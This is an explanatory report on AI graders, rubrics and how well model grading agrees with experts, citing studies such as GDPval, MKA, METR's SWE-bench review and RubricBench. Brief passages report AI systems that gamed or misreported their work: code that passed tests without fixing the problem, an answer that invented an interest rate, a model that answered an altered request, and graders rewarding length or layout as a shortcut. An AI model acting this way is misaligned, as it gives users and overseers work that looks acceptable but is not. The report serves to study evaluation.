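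| Model | All criteria | Criteria that older models passed | Remaining criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.3% | 95.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.9% | 96.4% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0% | 95.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.3% | 95.2% | 50.2% |

If the grading had left out the routine checks, the same deliverables from Fable 5.2 would have scored 57% instead of 73%. Neither score measures how many of the deliverables a client could use.

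One alternative is to count a deliverable as a success only if it meets every criterion. Singh and colleagues rejected this because one trivial miss, or one grading error, would fail the whole task. Even a deliverable with a 99% chance of meeting each of 71 independent criteria would meet all of them only about half the time. A more practical rule would let whoever writes the criteria mark the few failures that make the work unusable whatever its total. MKA labels each criterion as a primary or secondary objective, but 94.5% are labeled primary, so the labels would hardly narrow the list.

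The choice of tasks also affects Epoch's results. The team dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do. But if evaluators remove each task once AI masters it, AI may fail all the remaining tasks partly because of how they were selected, and the average understates how much of the organisation's work AI can do. With only 11 tasks from one employer, removing one can noticeably change the average.

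### Code that passes its tests but not its review

In software, researchers can directly compare written checks with professional approval. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which automatic tests check whether an AI system's code change solves the problem. In the projects themselves, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the main code. For its study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by five models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests.

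The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Standards may have shifted since the original merges, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally run. They judged the human changes to be 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches.

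METR allows for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not be merged. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points, which METR doesn't include in its calculations. If the true figure were 55%, the average gap would still be about 16 points, so the finding does not depend on the exact baseline.

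Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or passed the tests without fixing the original problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that passed the tests rose considerably, but the share that maintainers would merge stayed almost the same. This was because many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them but had poor code quality.

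The tests rejected few valid fixes. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one of those problems. So failing the tests was much stronger evidence that a change was bad than passing them was that a change was good.

The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored their usual requirement that changes include tests, which made the review easier to pass.

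Some of the maintainers' objections could go into a future rubric. A project's naming rules, for example, are easy to write down and check, but it is much harder to write a criterion for a change that breaks something nobody thought to test.

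## How a model is built to imitate expert judgement

A general-purpose AI model can give an opinion on a legal memo or a budget without special preparation. To make that opinion resemble an expert's, developers have to give the model some evidence of what experts want. They can write the experts' standard into its instructions, which may require no expert verdicts. Or they can train the model on thousands of verdicts, either to produce a score or to reason to a conclusion.

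### Prompting a general model

A prompted grader is an ordinary AI model that receives the task, the deliverable and grading instructions, without any change to the model itself. MKA's grader works this way. Singh and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna each task's rubric, and the experts contribute to the grade only through that rubric.

One rubric can also serve many tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, built RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes/no criteria for judging AI health advice. A panel led by an experienced physician worked through 4,000 real user questions and revised the criteria over several rounds. The criteria form a tree, with broad abilities such as medical skill at the top and individual criteria at the bottom, and a model picks the branches relevant to each question. Each branch's weight is split equally among the items directly below it. If the tree had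 four main branches, a criterion would be worth 5% of the total in a branch with five criteria but 12.5% in a branch with two. A criterion's weight therefore depends on how the panel grouped the criteria, not on how much harm a patient could suffer if the advice failed it.

Giving the AI grader a correct answer for reference usually helps too. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on picking the better of two answers to Chinese legal tasks, using 1,331 pairs. With a reference answer, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.8%. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, rose from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost matching Opus without a reference. On legal drafting tasks, though, GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 judged slightly less accurately with a reference. The drops are only 3 to 5 points on 124 pairs, but it makes sense that a single reference answer would help least with work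 that has many acceptable versions.

Developers can also use expert verdicts to improve the prompt. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a loop in which a second model studies the grader's mistakes on human-labelled examples and rewrites the rubric to prevent them. A right verdict for the wrong reason counts as a mistake. If a person fails a text because it contains a false statement and the grader fails it for being too long, the verdicts match but the rubric still needs correcting. Each label therefore provides more information, as long as the labellers write down their reasons.

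### Fitting a scoring model to comparisons

Developers can train a scoring model on thousands of comparisons. They take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, $r$, for each deliverable. They then adjust the model so that it gives higher numbers to the deliverables experts preferred.

The mathematics is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a deliverable's strength set to $e^{r}$. The predicted probability that an expert prefers deliverable $w$ to deliverable $l$ is then

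$$P(w \text{ beats } l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}.$$

A leaderboard estimates each competitor's strength from that competitor's results, but a scoring model computes a deliverable's strength from its content, so the model can score work that nobody has compared with anything else.

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to what the expert actually chose. If the expert preferred $w$, the loss for that pair is

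$$L = -\ln P(w \text{ beats } l).$$

Suppose the model scores two memos at 1.2 and 0.4, and the expert preferred the first. The difference of 0.8 means the model gave the expert's choice a probability of 0.69, for a loss of 0.37. If the expert had preferred the second memo, that probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training raises the preferred memo's score and lowers the other's, and the adjustment is more than twice as large in the second case because the model's prediction was further from the expert's choice.

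A scoring model's scores are meaningful only relative to each other, like the strengths on a leaderboard, so the model can rank two memos but has no pass mark. To use it to accept or reject work, someone must collect accept-or-reject decisions from experts and find the score that best separates the accepted work from the rejected work.

### Rewarding a model that reasons first

A model that gives only a score doesn't explain it and has no chance to check anything first. Newer graders write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and developers train them by trial and error. In *J1*, a study from Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the model a request and two answers and let it write several chains of reasoning, each ending in a verdict.

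A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then makes the reasoning behind an attempt more likely if its reward was above the average for the group of attempts, and less likely if it was below. If six of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct attempt is 0.25 above it and each wrong one is 0.75 below. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, but the trained models still listed criteria, wrote their own reference answers and rechecked the work they were judging.

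A model's verdict can change when the order of the two answers is swapped, so Whitehouse and colleagues also tried giving the reward only if the verdict was correct in both orders. This works against a bias that the researchers already knew about and could test for automatically.

For J1, the researchers built 22,000 pairs of answers in which they could assume which was better, and used those assumptions as the "correct" verdicts instead of asking experts. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was wrong. For 17,000 chat requests, the worse answer came from an AI model that altered the request and answered the altered version, as if a client had asked for a three-page summary and received a ten-page one.

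The results suggest that training on such pairs improves a grader's ability to find errors more than its agreement with people's preferences. On a benchmark called PPE, training raised the larger J1 model's accuracy on questions with a right answer from 65.7% to 72.9%, but raised its agreement with people's preferences between chatbot answers only from 65.9% to 66.3%. A Bradley–Terry scoring model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on 237,000 pairs, did better on the preferences (68.3%) than on the questions with a right answer (66.7%). The two systems differ in size and starting model as well as method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

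Huang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of the two types of grader, because they trained both from the same starting models on the same 39,000 pairs of legal answers.

| Starting model | Prompt only | Prompt with reference answer | Trained to score | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 82.3% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |

Training to reason improved both models by 3 to 5 points. Training to score improved the older model, Qwen2.5, by almost 7 points but made the newer one, Qwen3, worse. Giving Qwen3 a reference answer helped more than either kind of training. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers of legal graders are better off prompting a strong general model.

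The training labels here also came from an AI model. GPT-5.2 scored six answers to each question against a reference, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a grader to match the median verdict of several leading AI models on each rubric criterion. Using the median removes an error made by one model, but not an error shared by most of them.

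Human judgements are expensive, so researchers may reserve them for testing. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for example, tests a story grader on 500 comparisons by professional screenwriters. This is a good way to check whether a grader judges as experts do, but 500 comparisons are few for training one.

### One grading run in MKA

The workforce planning workbook described earlier, with its 90 criteria, shows how a prompted grader handles a real file. The grader starts in a fresh sandbox (an isolated computer environment with no internet access) containing the workbook and the AI system's closing message. It also receives the original request and the wording and weight of every criterion. It doesn't get the input files, which include the charts from which the AI system had to read the flows between departments, but it can still apply the rubric because the rubric gives the expected values.

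The instructions advise the grader to convert the workbook to PDF, turn the pages into images and look at them one at a time. The images show what a person would see, including colors, charts and the company logo. Wide tables can run off the edge of a page, so the grader also exports each sheet as plain text.

AI systems often build workbooks with code, which can leave a formula in a cell without its calculated result. A program that reads only results will find the cell empty, though a person opening the file in Excel would see a total. The grader must read the formula, and calculate the result if necessary, before it reports a value as missing.

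In *RubricCraft*, a Microsoft study of spreadsheet grading, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recalculated every workbook before showing it to their grader. This roughly halved how often the grader's verdict changed when it graded the same file again, and removed about a third of its false passes.

For each criterion, MKA's grader writes a justification, then a pass or fail, and lists the files it relied on. The justification comes first because a language model produces text from start to finish, so a justification written afterwards could support the verdict but not influence it. The grader submits all 90 verdicts together, and the software checks that none is missing before it calculates the score.

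Withholding the input files saves the grader from redoing the task and perhaps getting it wrong. But it also means that errors outside the rubric do not lower the score. If the workbook contained a confident note about staffing that contradicted the source records, and no criterion covered it, the grader could not detect the error. The experts in the agreement study had the input files, but they too could only mark the listed criteria.

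Most of the warnings in the grader's prompt are about failing good work by mistake, for example because a program overlooked text inside a table. The grader's remaining mistakes are somewhat more often false passes than false failures, and the one-sided warnings may contribute to this. In some false passes, the grader accepted a correct figure that appeared somewhere in the file, although the AI system gave a different one as its answer. The grader also sometimes failed interactive deliverables that worked, because it read their code without running them.

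### GDPval's grader and what OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's grader for GDPval has a harder task than MKA's grader, which can look up the expected answer in the rubric. The GDPval grader makes the same pairwise comparisons as the human experts, so it has to judge how much a wrong figure matters relative to an ugly layout.

Patwardhan and colleagues built the grader on GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. It uses "a variety of tools" to analyse the files and grades each submission three times, according to a report from OpenAI's grading service. The report is reproduced in the documentation of Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests.

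The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader often could not grade them or was unlikely to do so reliably. It has no internet access, so it cannot grade a task that requires finding music online. It can run only Python, which ruled out three software development tasks. It is also poor at transcribing speech and interpreting other sounds. Some fonts are missing, so a few human deliverables do not display as intended, and the grader could mark them down for presentation.

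Twelve tasks are only 5% of the total, but they are spread unevenly across occupations. The public set has five tasks per occupation, but the automatic score for software developers is based on only two of them.

The paper says the team trained this grader to compare deliverables "in the style of industry professional experts", and OpenAI's announcement says the grader estimates how experts would judge them. Neither gives the training method, the data or the number of comparisons. The grader might be a reasoning model rewarded for matching expert verdicts, or a model that simply learned to copy them.

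Most importantly, OpenAI does not say whether it trained the grader on the same tasks it later used to measure the 66% agreement with experts. If it did, the grader would probably agree with experts less often on new tasks. MKA's grader is easier to examine because Singh and colleagues published its full prompt and ten sample tasks with their rubrics.

### Rubrics written by models

A prompted grader with a good rubric needs no training, but experts take hours to write each rubric. Having a model write it would save that time. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse the grading is with model-written rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in areas such as coding, science and general chat, each with a known human preference. Two annotators independently wrote a short list of yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and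 a senior reviewer merged the lists. Each model then graded the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote, and with the human one.

| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. The scores without a human rubric are so low partly because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. The gap of 22 to 28 points between model-written and human rubrics would probably be smaller on ordinary work, but it shows that these models could apply a good standard much better than they could write one.

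In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead. The grader applied that rubric correctly, so it passed an answer that made up a rate of 3% and failed one that asked for the rate but gave no number.

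Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria produced by five methods of generating rubrics with human criteria. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. The researchers call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh, since some could be sensible points that the annotators left out. The human criteria that the methods missed are the bigger problem. The method that recovered the most human criteria began with general criteria chosen by people.

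Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% no matter how many rubrics it generated, but with human criteria it rose from 75% to 85% as the number of criteria increased from two to eight.

Specialist fields show a similar pattern. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that model-written rubrics for health questions miss the detailed clinical criteria in human ones. When Huang and colleagues asked models grading legal work to write a rubric before choosing, Claude Opus 4.7 did about a point worse and Kimi K2.5 nearly nine points worse. The researchers suspect the rubrics were too general, listing clarity and completeness where a lawyer would name the specific legal issue. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that different models write quite different rubrics for the same task, so the choice of model to write the rubric can change the grade.

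Even with a human rubric, about 15% of the verdicts in RubricBench were wrong. In one coding task, the grader wrote that an answer failed an essential requirement, then chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. Software that calculated the result from the verdicts on individual requirements, as MKA's does, would have prevented this.

The RubricCraft team looks for criteria missing from a rubric by comparing several attempts at the task. In their invented example, a user wants a column of totals added to a sales sheet. One attempt enters formulas, and another pastes in the same totals as fixed values. Both satisfy a rubric that checks only whether the totals are correct, but the fixed values will be wrong as soon as somebody edits a sale. Comparing the attempts reveals the missing criterion. The same method can expose criteria that good work fails, that every attempt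 passes, or that are too vague to check.

On a set of spreadsheet tasks, RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong workbooks, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task alone. RubricCraft had the advantage of being given the changes that the reference solution made to the original workbook. Its first drafts did about as well as its revised rubrics, so most of the gain appears to come from that extra information and better instructions, not from comparing attempts. Hasanbeig and colleagues did not test RubricCraft's rubrics against ones written by human experts.

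Attempts from three different families of models led to more useful revisions. AI reviewers examined 19 of these revisions and judged 11 to be improvements and 4 to be regressions. Some of the regressions made the rubric accept a mistake that all three families had made.

Model-written drafts can still save experts a lot of time. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes another method for refining rubrics automatically, recommends that human experts always review and improve the result.

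### What imitation inherits

A grader trained on expert verdicts learns to predict them, whether or not they are right. Suppose two-thirds of experts prefer one report and one-third prefer the other. A Bradley–Terry scoring model has the lowest average loss when it gives the first report a two-thirds chance of winning, so its scores preserve some of the disagreement. A reasoning model that gets a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen expert does best by always picking the first report. Its average reward is then 0.67, compared with 0.56 if it picked each report as often as experts do. Its verdicts therefore omit the minority view, even if the experts in the minority were the ones who checked the formulas.

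The grader also learns mistakes that most experts share. If 80% of graders overlook a certain kind of spreadsheet error, a model that catches it will disagree with most of its training labels for that error, and training will make it more likely to overlook the error too. A prompted grader isn't trained on these labels, but it can miss errors that the rubric's author forgot to include.

A model trained to imitate experts also learns any feature that correlates with their approval. In Huang and colleagues' test pairs, the better answers were on average a third longer than the worse ones. Suppose experts prefer the longer document in 70% of training comparisons because it usually covers more ground. If a scoring model could detect only length, it would learn to give the longer document a 70% chance of winning, even when the extra pages were padding. A more capable model can use better evidence,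 but the loss does not penalise it for using length as long as length still helps to predict the verdict.

Such a shortcut can stop working as AI systems improve. The AI deliverables that GDPval's experts judged in 2025 often had broken formatting, so a grader trained on those verdicts could have learned to treat a clean layout as a sign of good work. Once AI systems routinely produce clean layouts, a clean layout is much weaker evidence of quality, but the grader will keep rewarding it until someone retrains it on new verdicts.

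Learning from experts' work instead of their verdicts carries a similar risk. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics on which expert human writing scores well above AI writing, then trains an AI writer to close the gap. Experts don't need to grade anything, since good human writing already exists. But some differences between the two kinds of writing, such as how often they use certain punctuation, may have nothing to do with quality. The researchers also warn that the rubrics may be biased towards the model they trained against.

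## Studies of how often model graders agree with experts

GDPval's model grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A large part of both percentages is agreement by chance, and the gap looks bigger once that is removed. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the uncorrected gap as only 5%, which makes the grader sound nearly interchangeable with a professional.

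### Correcting GDPval's agreement for chance

Suppose, purely for illustration, that graders prefer the human deliverable in 40% of comparisons, call a tie in 15% and prefer the model's in 45%. Two graders who ignored the deliverables and guessed at those rates would give the same verdict 0.40² + 0.15² + 0.45² = 38.5% of the time. In another 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of comparisons, exactly one of them would call a tie, which earns half credit under GDPval's formula. Guessing would therefore produce an agreement rate of

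$$p_e = 0.385 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.255 \approx 0.51.$$

Putting the two observed rates into the formula for kappa gives

$$\frac{0.708 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.40 \text{ between experts,} \qquad \frac{0.657 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.30 \text{ for the grader.}$$

On these assumptions, the grader gets about three-quarters of the way from guessing to the experts' level. Dividing the raw percentages would give 93% instead. The example assumes that the grader calls ties as often as experts do, but this assumption has little effect on the result. If the grader never called a tie, its corrected figure would be 0.31.

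The split between wins and losses affects the agreement rate much more. When one side nearly always wins, two graders who usually pick that side will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the work.

| Human better / tie / model better (invented) | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|
| 40% / 15% / 45% | 51% |
| 60% / 15% / 25% | 57% |
| 80% / 8% / 12% | 73% |
| 95% / 3% / 2% | 93% |

GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its GDPval comparisons, so its results probably resembled the third row. In that row, guessing alone produces more agreement than the experts' overall average of 70.8%. This partly explains why agreement was highest for the weakest models.

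GDPval's published averages combine weak and strong models, so the true baseline was probably higher than 51%. Using the 57% from the second row instead lowers the corrected figures to 0.32 for experts and 0.20 for the grader.

The five points can also be expressed as error rates. In the earlier case, each expert identifies the better deliverable 82% of the time, ignoring ties. A grader whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs would have to be right about 74% of the time to agree with them on 65.7% of pairs. It would then be wrong on 26% of pairs, compared with 18% for a single expert, which is nearly one and a half times as many mistakes. If the grader and the experts tend to be misled by the same things, such as an attractive layout, the grader's true accuracy is lower still.

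Under the same assumptions, even a perfect grader would agree with these experts only 82% of the time. Another ordinary expert would be expected to agree with them 71% of the time, and a very good model grader could exceed that rate.

The gap was smallest when the grader judged work by other companies' models. The grader agreed with experts less on work by OpenAI's stronger models, although it was itself an OpenAI model. The 65.7% does not cover the 12 excluded tasks or any attempt for which the grader failed to return a valid score.

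### The errors of MKA's grader

In the study by Singh and colleagues, MKA's grader agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria, for a kappa of 0.91, and the three experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Disagreement between the grader and experts was therefore about 19 times as common as disagreement among experts (3.8% compared with 0.2%). In GDPval, it was only about a sixth more common (34.3% compared with 29.2%). MKA's grader agrees with experts far more often than GDPval's does, but by this ratio it is much further from matching how often experts agree with each other.

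Singh and colleagues also measured false passes and false fails separately, taking the majority verdict of the three experts as correct. The grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those they passed. The experts failed 34.2% of the criteria in the study. At that rate, grading 1,000 criteria would produce about 24 false passes and 14 false fails.

Because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, the overall pass rate was only about one percentage point too high. Scores for whole deliverables had a correlation of 0.97 with the experts' scores. Individual verdicts are less dependable. At this error rate, a deliverable with 71 criteria will have two or three wrong verdicts on average, and one of them could concern the figure the client cares about most.

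Some of the false passes came from leniency, such as when the content was right but lacked a label the criterion required. Many of the false fails occurred because the grader required a particular wording or structure when the experts accepted an equivalent.

These estimates are uncertain because they come from only 50 deliverables, and the true false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6% to 11.4%. They also cover only high-weight criteria. The headline figure of 96.2% depends on the mix of passes and fails, so the two separate error rates better predict how the grader will do on other work, at least if that work contains similar kinds of mistakes.

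### Results from medicine, law, business and student essays

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses a model to grade answers in health conversations against physicians' rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, each with 30 criteria. Nagl collected the studies of automatic grading in law published up to October 2026. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, graded AI answers to business-school cases. ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment* summarises the results of a Cambridge-led project in which three AI models marked 761 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities.

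| Task | Model grader | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: 34 shared criteria | GPT-4.1 | Range of agreement among physicians | Within that range |
| Chinese clinical cases: 82,500 verdicts on criteria | GPT-5.1 | Macro-F1 of 0.772 between two groups of physicians | 0.759 |
| The same clinical cases | Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.772 | 0.826 |
| US legal research: 341 criteria | Models from three providers | Kappa of 0.64 between attorneys | 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority of three attorneys |
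| German public-law mock exam: 16 scripts | A model with the solution and grading scheme | Weighted kappa of 0.91 between instructor and assistants | 0.91 |
| Business cases: 10 answers, each graded by three people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% of pairs of human scores within ten points | 40% within ten points; rank correlation of 0.54 |
| Psychology essays: 761 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Marks awarded by the universities | Same degree band for 35% to 63%, depending on the university |

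The measures differ from row to row, so a grader should be compared only with the human baseline beside it. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for the criteria that an answer met and one for those it didn't. Each score combines the share of those criteria that the grader identified with how often it was right when it gave that verdict. A perfect grader scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 on the clinical cases.

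The HealthBench result, which Nagl reports, covers only criteria that many conversations share, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to a doctor, and not those that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

Agreement between model graders and experts varies widely on legal work. Open models that graded German criminal-law solutions without a rubric or sample solution had almost no correlation with the human grades. On the public-law exam in the table, giving the grader a rubric and sample solution raised its weighted kappa from 0.58 to 0.91, but this estimate is rough because there were only 16 scripts. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4's rankings of legal work correlated with lawyers' rankings at 0.38 when it compared outputs and at 0.20 when it used the rubric.

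### Matching the experts while being too harsh

On the clinical cases, GPT-5.1 agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other, but it graded more strictly. Its agreement score with the two groups of physicians averaged 0.759, compared with 0.772 between the groups. It passed only 36.9% of the criteria, while the groups passed 51.0% and 54.3%.

Together with the macro-F1 scores, those pass rates imply that GPT-5.1 failed roughly 35% to 40% of the criteria that physicians passed, but passed only about 8% or 9% of those they failed. Its mistakes were therefore mostly from being too strict, the opposite of MKA's grader. The two groups of physicians passed similar shares of criteria, so their disagreements largely cancelled out, while GPT-5.1's disagreements lowered nearly every score, a difference that an agreement figure alone would not show.

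Zheng and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 as their main grader partly because it was strict, which makes their published scores conservative. When they regraded the whole benchmark with the model trained on physicians' verdicts, the ranking changed less than the scores. Four of the top five AI systems stayed in the top five, though only two of the top three stayed in the top three.

### Agreeing with experts more than they agree with each other

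The trained model's agreement score was 0.826, well above the 0.772 between the two groups of physicians. Each group has its own quirks, so a model that learns what physicians typically decide can agree with both groups more than they agree with each other. The higher score therefore does not make the model a better judge than a physician.

The test answers came from 11 AI systems whose work had not appeared in the training data, but the 250 cases appear to have been the same ones used in training. The model had probably already learned how physicians apply the criteria for those cases, so its score on new cases could be lower.

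The legal research study compared individual attorneys with each other, but it compared the model graders with the majority verdict of three attorneys, which is a more reliable standard. Nagl warns that the two comparisons are not like for like.

Suppose half the criteria deserve a pass, and each attorney independently gives the right verdict on 90% of them. Two attorneys would then agree on 82% of criteria, for a kappa of 0.64, which is what the study found. The majority of three attorneys would be right about 97% of the time, and an equally accurate fourth attorney would have a kappa of about 0.76 with that majority. On these assumptions, the model graders' 0.71 to 0.73 is slightly worse than another attorney would have achieved, even though it is higher than the attorneys' 0.64 with each other.

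### Experts who grade first and experts who endorse

Experts can give very different answers when they grade independently than when they are asked whether they accept a grade. Patel and colleagues did both with the same people. In one of their cases, the AI must advise a hospital's chief medical officer on whether to promote a gifted clinician who clashes with its collaborative culture. The researchers used one model to turn each instructor's solution into a checklist and another to grade answers against it.

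Three experienced graders of business-school cases first wrote their own checklists and graded the answers without seeing the automated versions. Only 40% of the automated scores fell within ten percentage points of a person's score. When the graders then saw the automated score and the reasoning behind it, they rated it acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time. In 74% of cases, they preferred it to their own score or thought the two equally good.

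The graders may have deferred to a confident explanation; Nagl notes that second examiners drift towards a grade they have already seen. Or the graders may have believed that a range of scores was reasonable for such open-ended work. Either way, a grade could pass this check while being more than ten points away from the expert's own, so passing is weak evidence that the grade is accurate. Mixing some deliberately wrong grades in with the real ones would show how often experts accept wrong grades that seem plausible.

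The independent scores are better evidence, but there are few of them. Even if all 30 human gradings were statistically independent, a rank correlation of 0.54 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.75. The real uncertainty is greater because the gradings cover only ten answers. The difference between 40% and 46.7% is two pairs of scores out of 30.

The study also found, on a small scale, that experts who write their own rubrics often reach different grades. Fewer than half of the pairs of human scores were within ten points of each other, and one answer received scores from 0% to 100% depending on who had written the rubric. The model grader came close to the human level of agreement, which was low.

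### Errors on the best and worst work

A grader can be about right on average and still misjudge the strongest and weakest deliverables, as the models did with the psychology essays. Zhang (2026), in *AI与人*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the researchers varied how detailed the marking criteria were and how they calibrated the models, and even supplied the expected distribution of marks. The models' marks still bunched in the middle. They came closest to the examiners' marks for essays in the 50s. On average, the models gave several points too few to an essay that examiners had marked at 75 and several too many to one marked at 50.

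Correlations don't show whether a grader bunches its marks too closely together. British universities generally award a first for 70 or more, an upper second for 60 to 69, a lower second for 50 to 59 and a third for 40 to 49. A grader that halved every essay's distance from 60 would turn a 75 into 67.5, so a first would become an upper second, and a 45 into 52.5, so a third would become a lower second. Its marks would correlate perfectly with the examiners' and put the essays in the same order, but no essay that the examiners marked below 80 would get a first.

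Some of the pull towards the middle would appear with any second marker, human or AI. Some essays marked at 75 got that mark because the examiner was generous, so a second examiner would give the essays in that group slightly less on average. A fair test therefore needs a second human mark for the same essays, to show how much closer to the middle the models' marks are than a second examiner's.

The agreement on degree bands needs a similar comparison, because if half of the essays belonged in one band, a grader that put every essay there would be right half the time. The three universities' results are also weak evidence of which university's essays are easiest for AI to mark, because the universities contributed different kinds of work. Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026) points out that Cambridge contributed invigilated exams,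 Manchester Metropolitan coursework and Nottingham a mixture.

The models also gave higher marks to longer essays with more complex vocabulary and sentences, a pattern that ThePrint's *Can AI grade better than professors?* describes as style over substance. Better students may well write longer essays and know more words, so the pattern alone doesn't prove bias. Nagl cites studies in which human graders also gave higher marks to longer law exams and to those with more legal jargon. To show that models reward length and vocabulary more than examiners do, a study would need to compare their marks on essays with equally good arguments.

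Model graders may also misjudge unusual work. In a Thai study covered in Nagl's survey, three bar examiners and 26 models graded the same essays. Where the grading rules didn't cover an issue and the examiners split, 22 of the models gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's. None matched the minority's, although the minority's reading was defensible. Such cases would barely affect an average over many ordinary essays.

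How much such errors matter depends on how people use the grades. Choosing the best of ten drafts requires a grader that can tell very good work from good work, while screening out drafts that are unfit to send requires one that can recognise bad work. Accurate marks for middling drafts help little with either task.

### New deliverables and new versions of the grader

An agreement study tests a particular grader on particular deliverables, and both keep changing. On GDPval, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% agreement among the experts themselves. Both figures are based on 2025 models' work and may be too high for current models' work.

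Nagl cites evidence that model graders without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions the graders can answer themselves. If so, a grader of fixed ability would become less trustworthy as the systems it grades overtake it, which is when its grades matter most. This is a greater risk for GDPval's grader than for MKA's, whose rubric contains the answers.

Answers from stronger systems are not always harder to grade, though. In the clinical study, GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 11 systems, and the two groups of physicians agreed well on its answers (0.812). They agreed less on answers from Claude Opus 4.6 (0.715) and Kimi K2.5 (0.706). The answers that were hard to grade were often broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid, and physicians differed on whether to give credit for what was implied.

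A model grader's severity can change when its developer updates the underlying model. Nagl reports shifts of up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A system could therefore appear to improve or decline without any change in its work. Tracking scores over time requires keeping the same version of the grader, or having experts grade a fresh sample whenever the version changes.

### What model graders do well

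Consistency is the clearest advantage of model graders. Zhang reports that when the Cambridge-led team had a model mark the same essay at different times, the mark hardly changed. Human examiners are more easily influenced by things that should not count. Nagl cites studies in which law grades rose with legible handwriting, and others in which grades in German state exams differed by gender and by the origin of the candidate's name. Giving a model only the typed text withholds the handwriting and the name, but anonymous typed exams would do the same for human examiners.

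Speed and cost matter as much as agreement with experts. Grading 11 systems on all 2,500 clinical cases takes 825,000 verdicts on individual criteria. In the agreement study, two groups totaling 135 physicians each supplied a tenth as many verdicts for the same systems. GPT-5.1 graded the full set, and the trained model that agreed best with physicians is small enough for a hospital or research group to run on its own computers.

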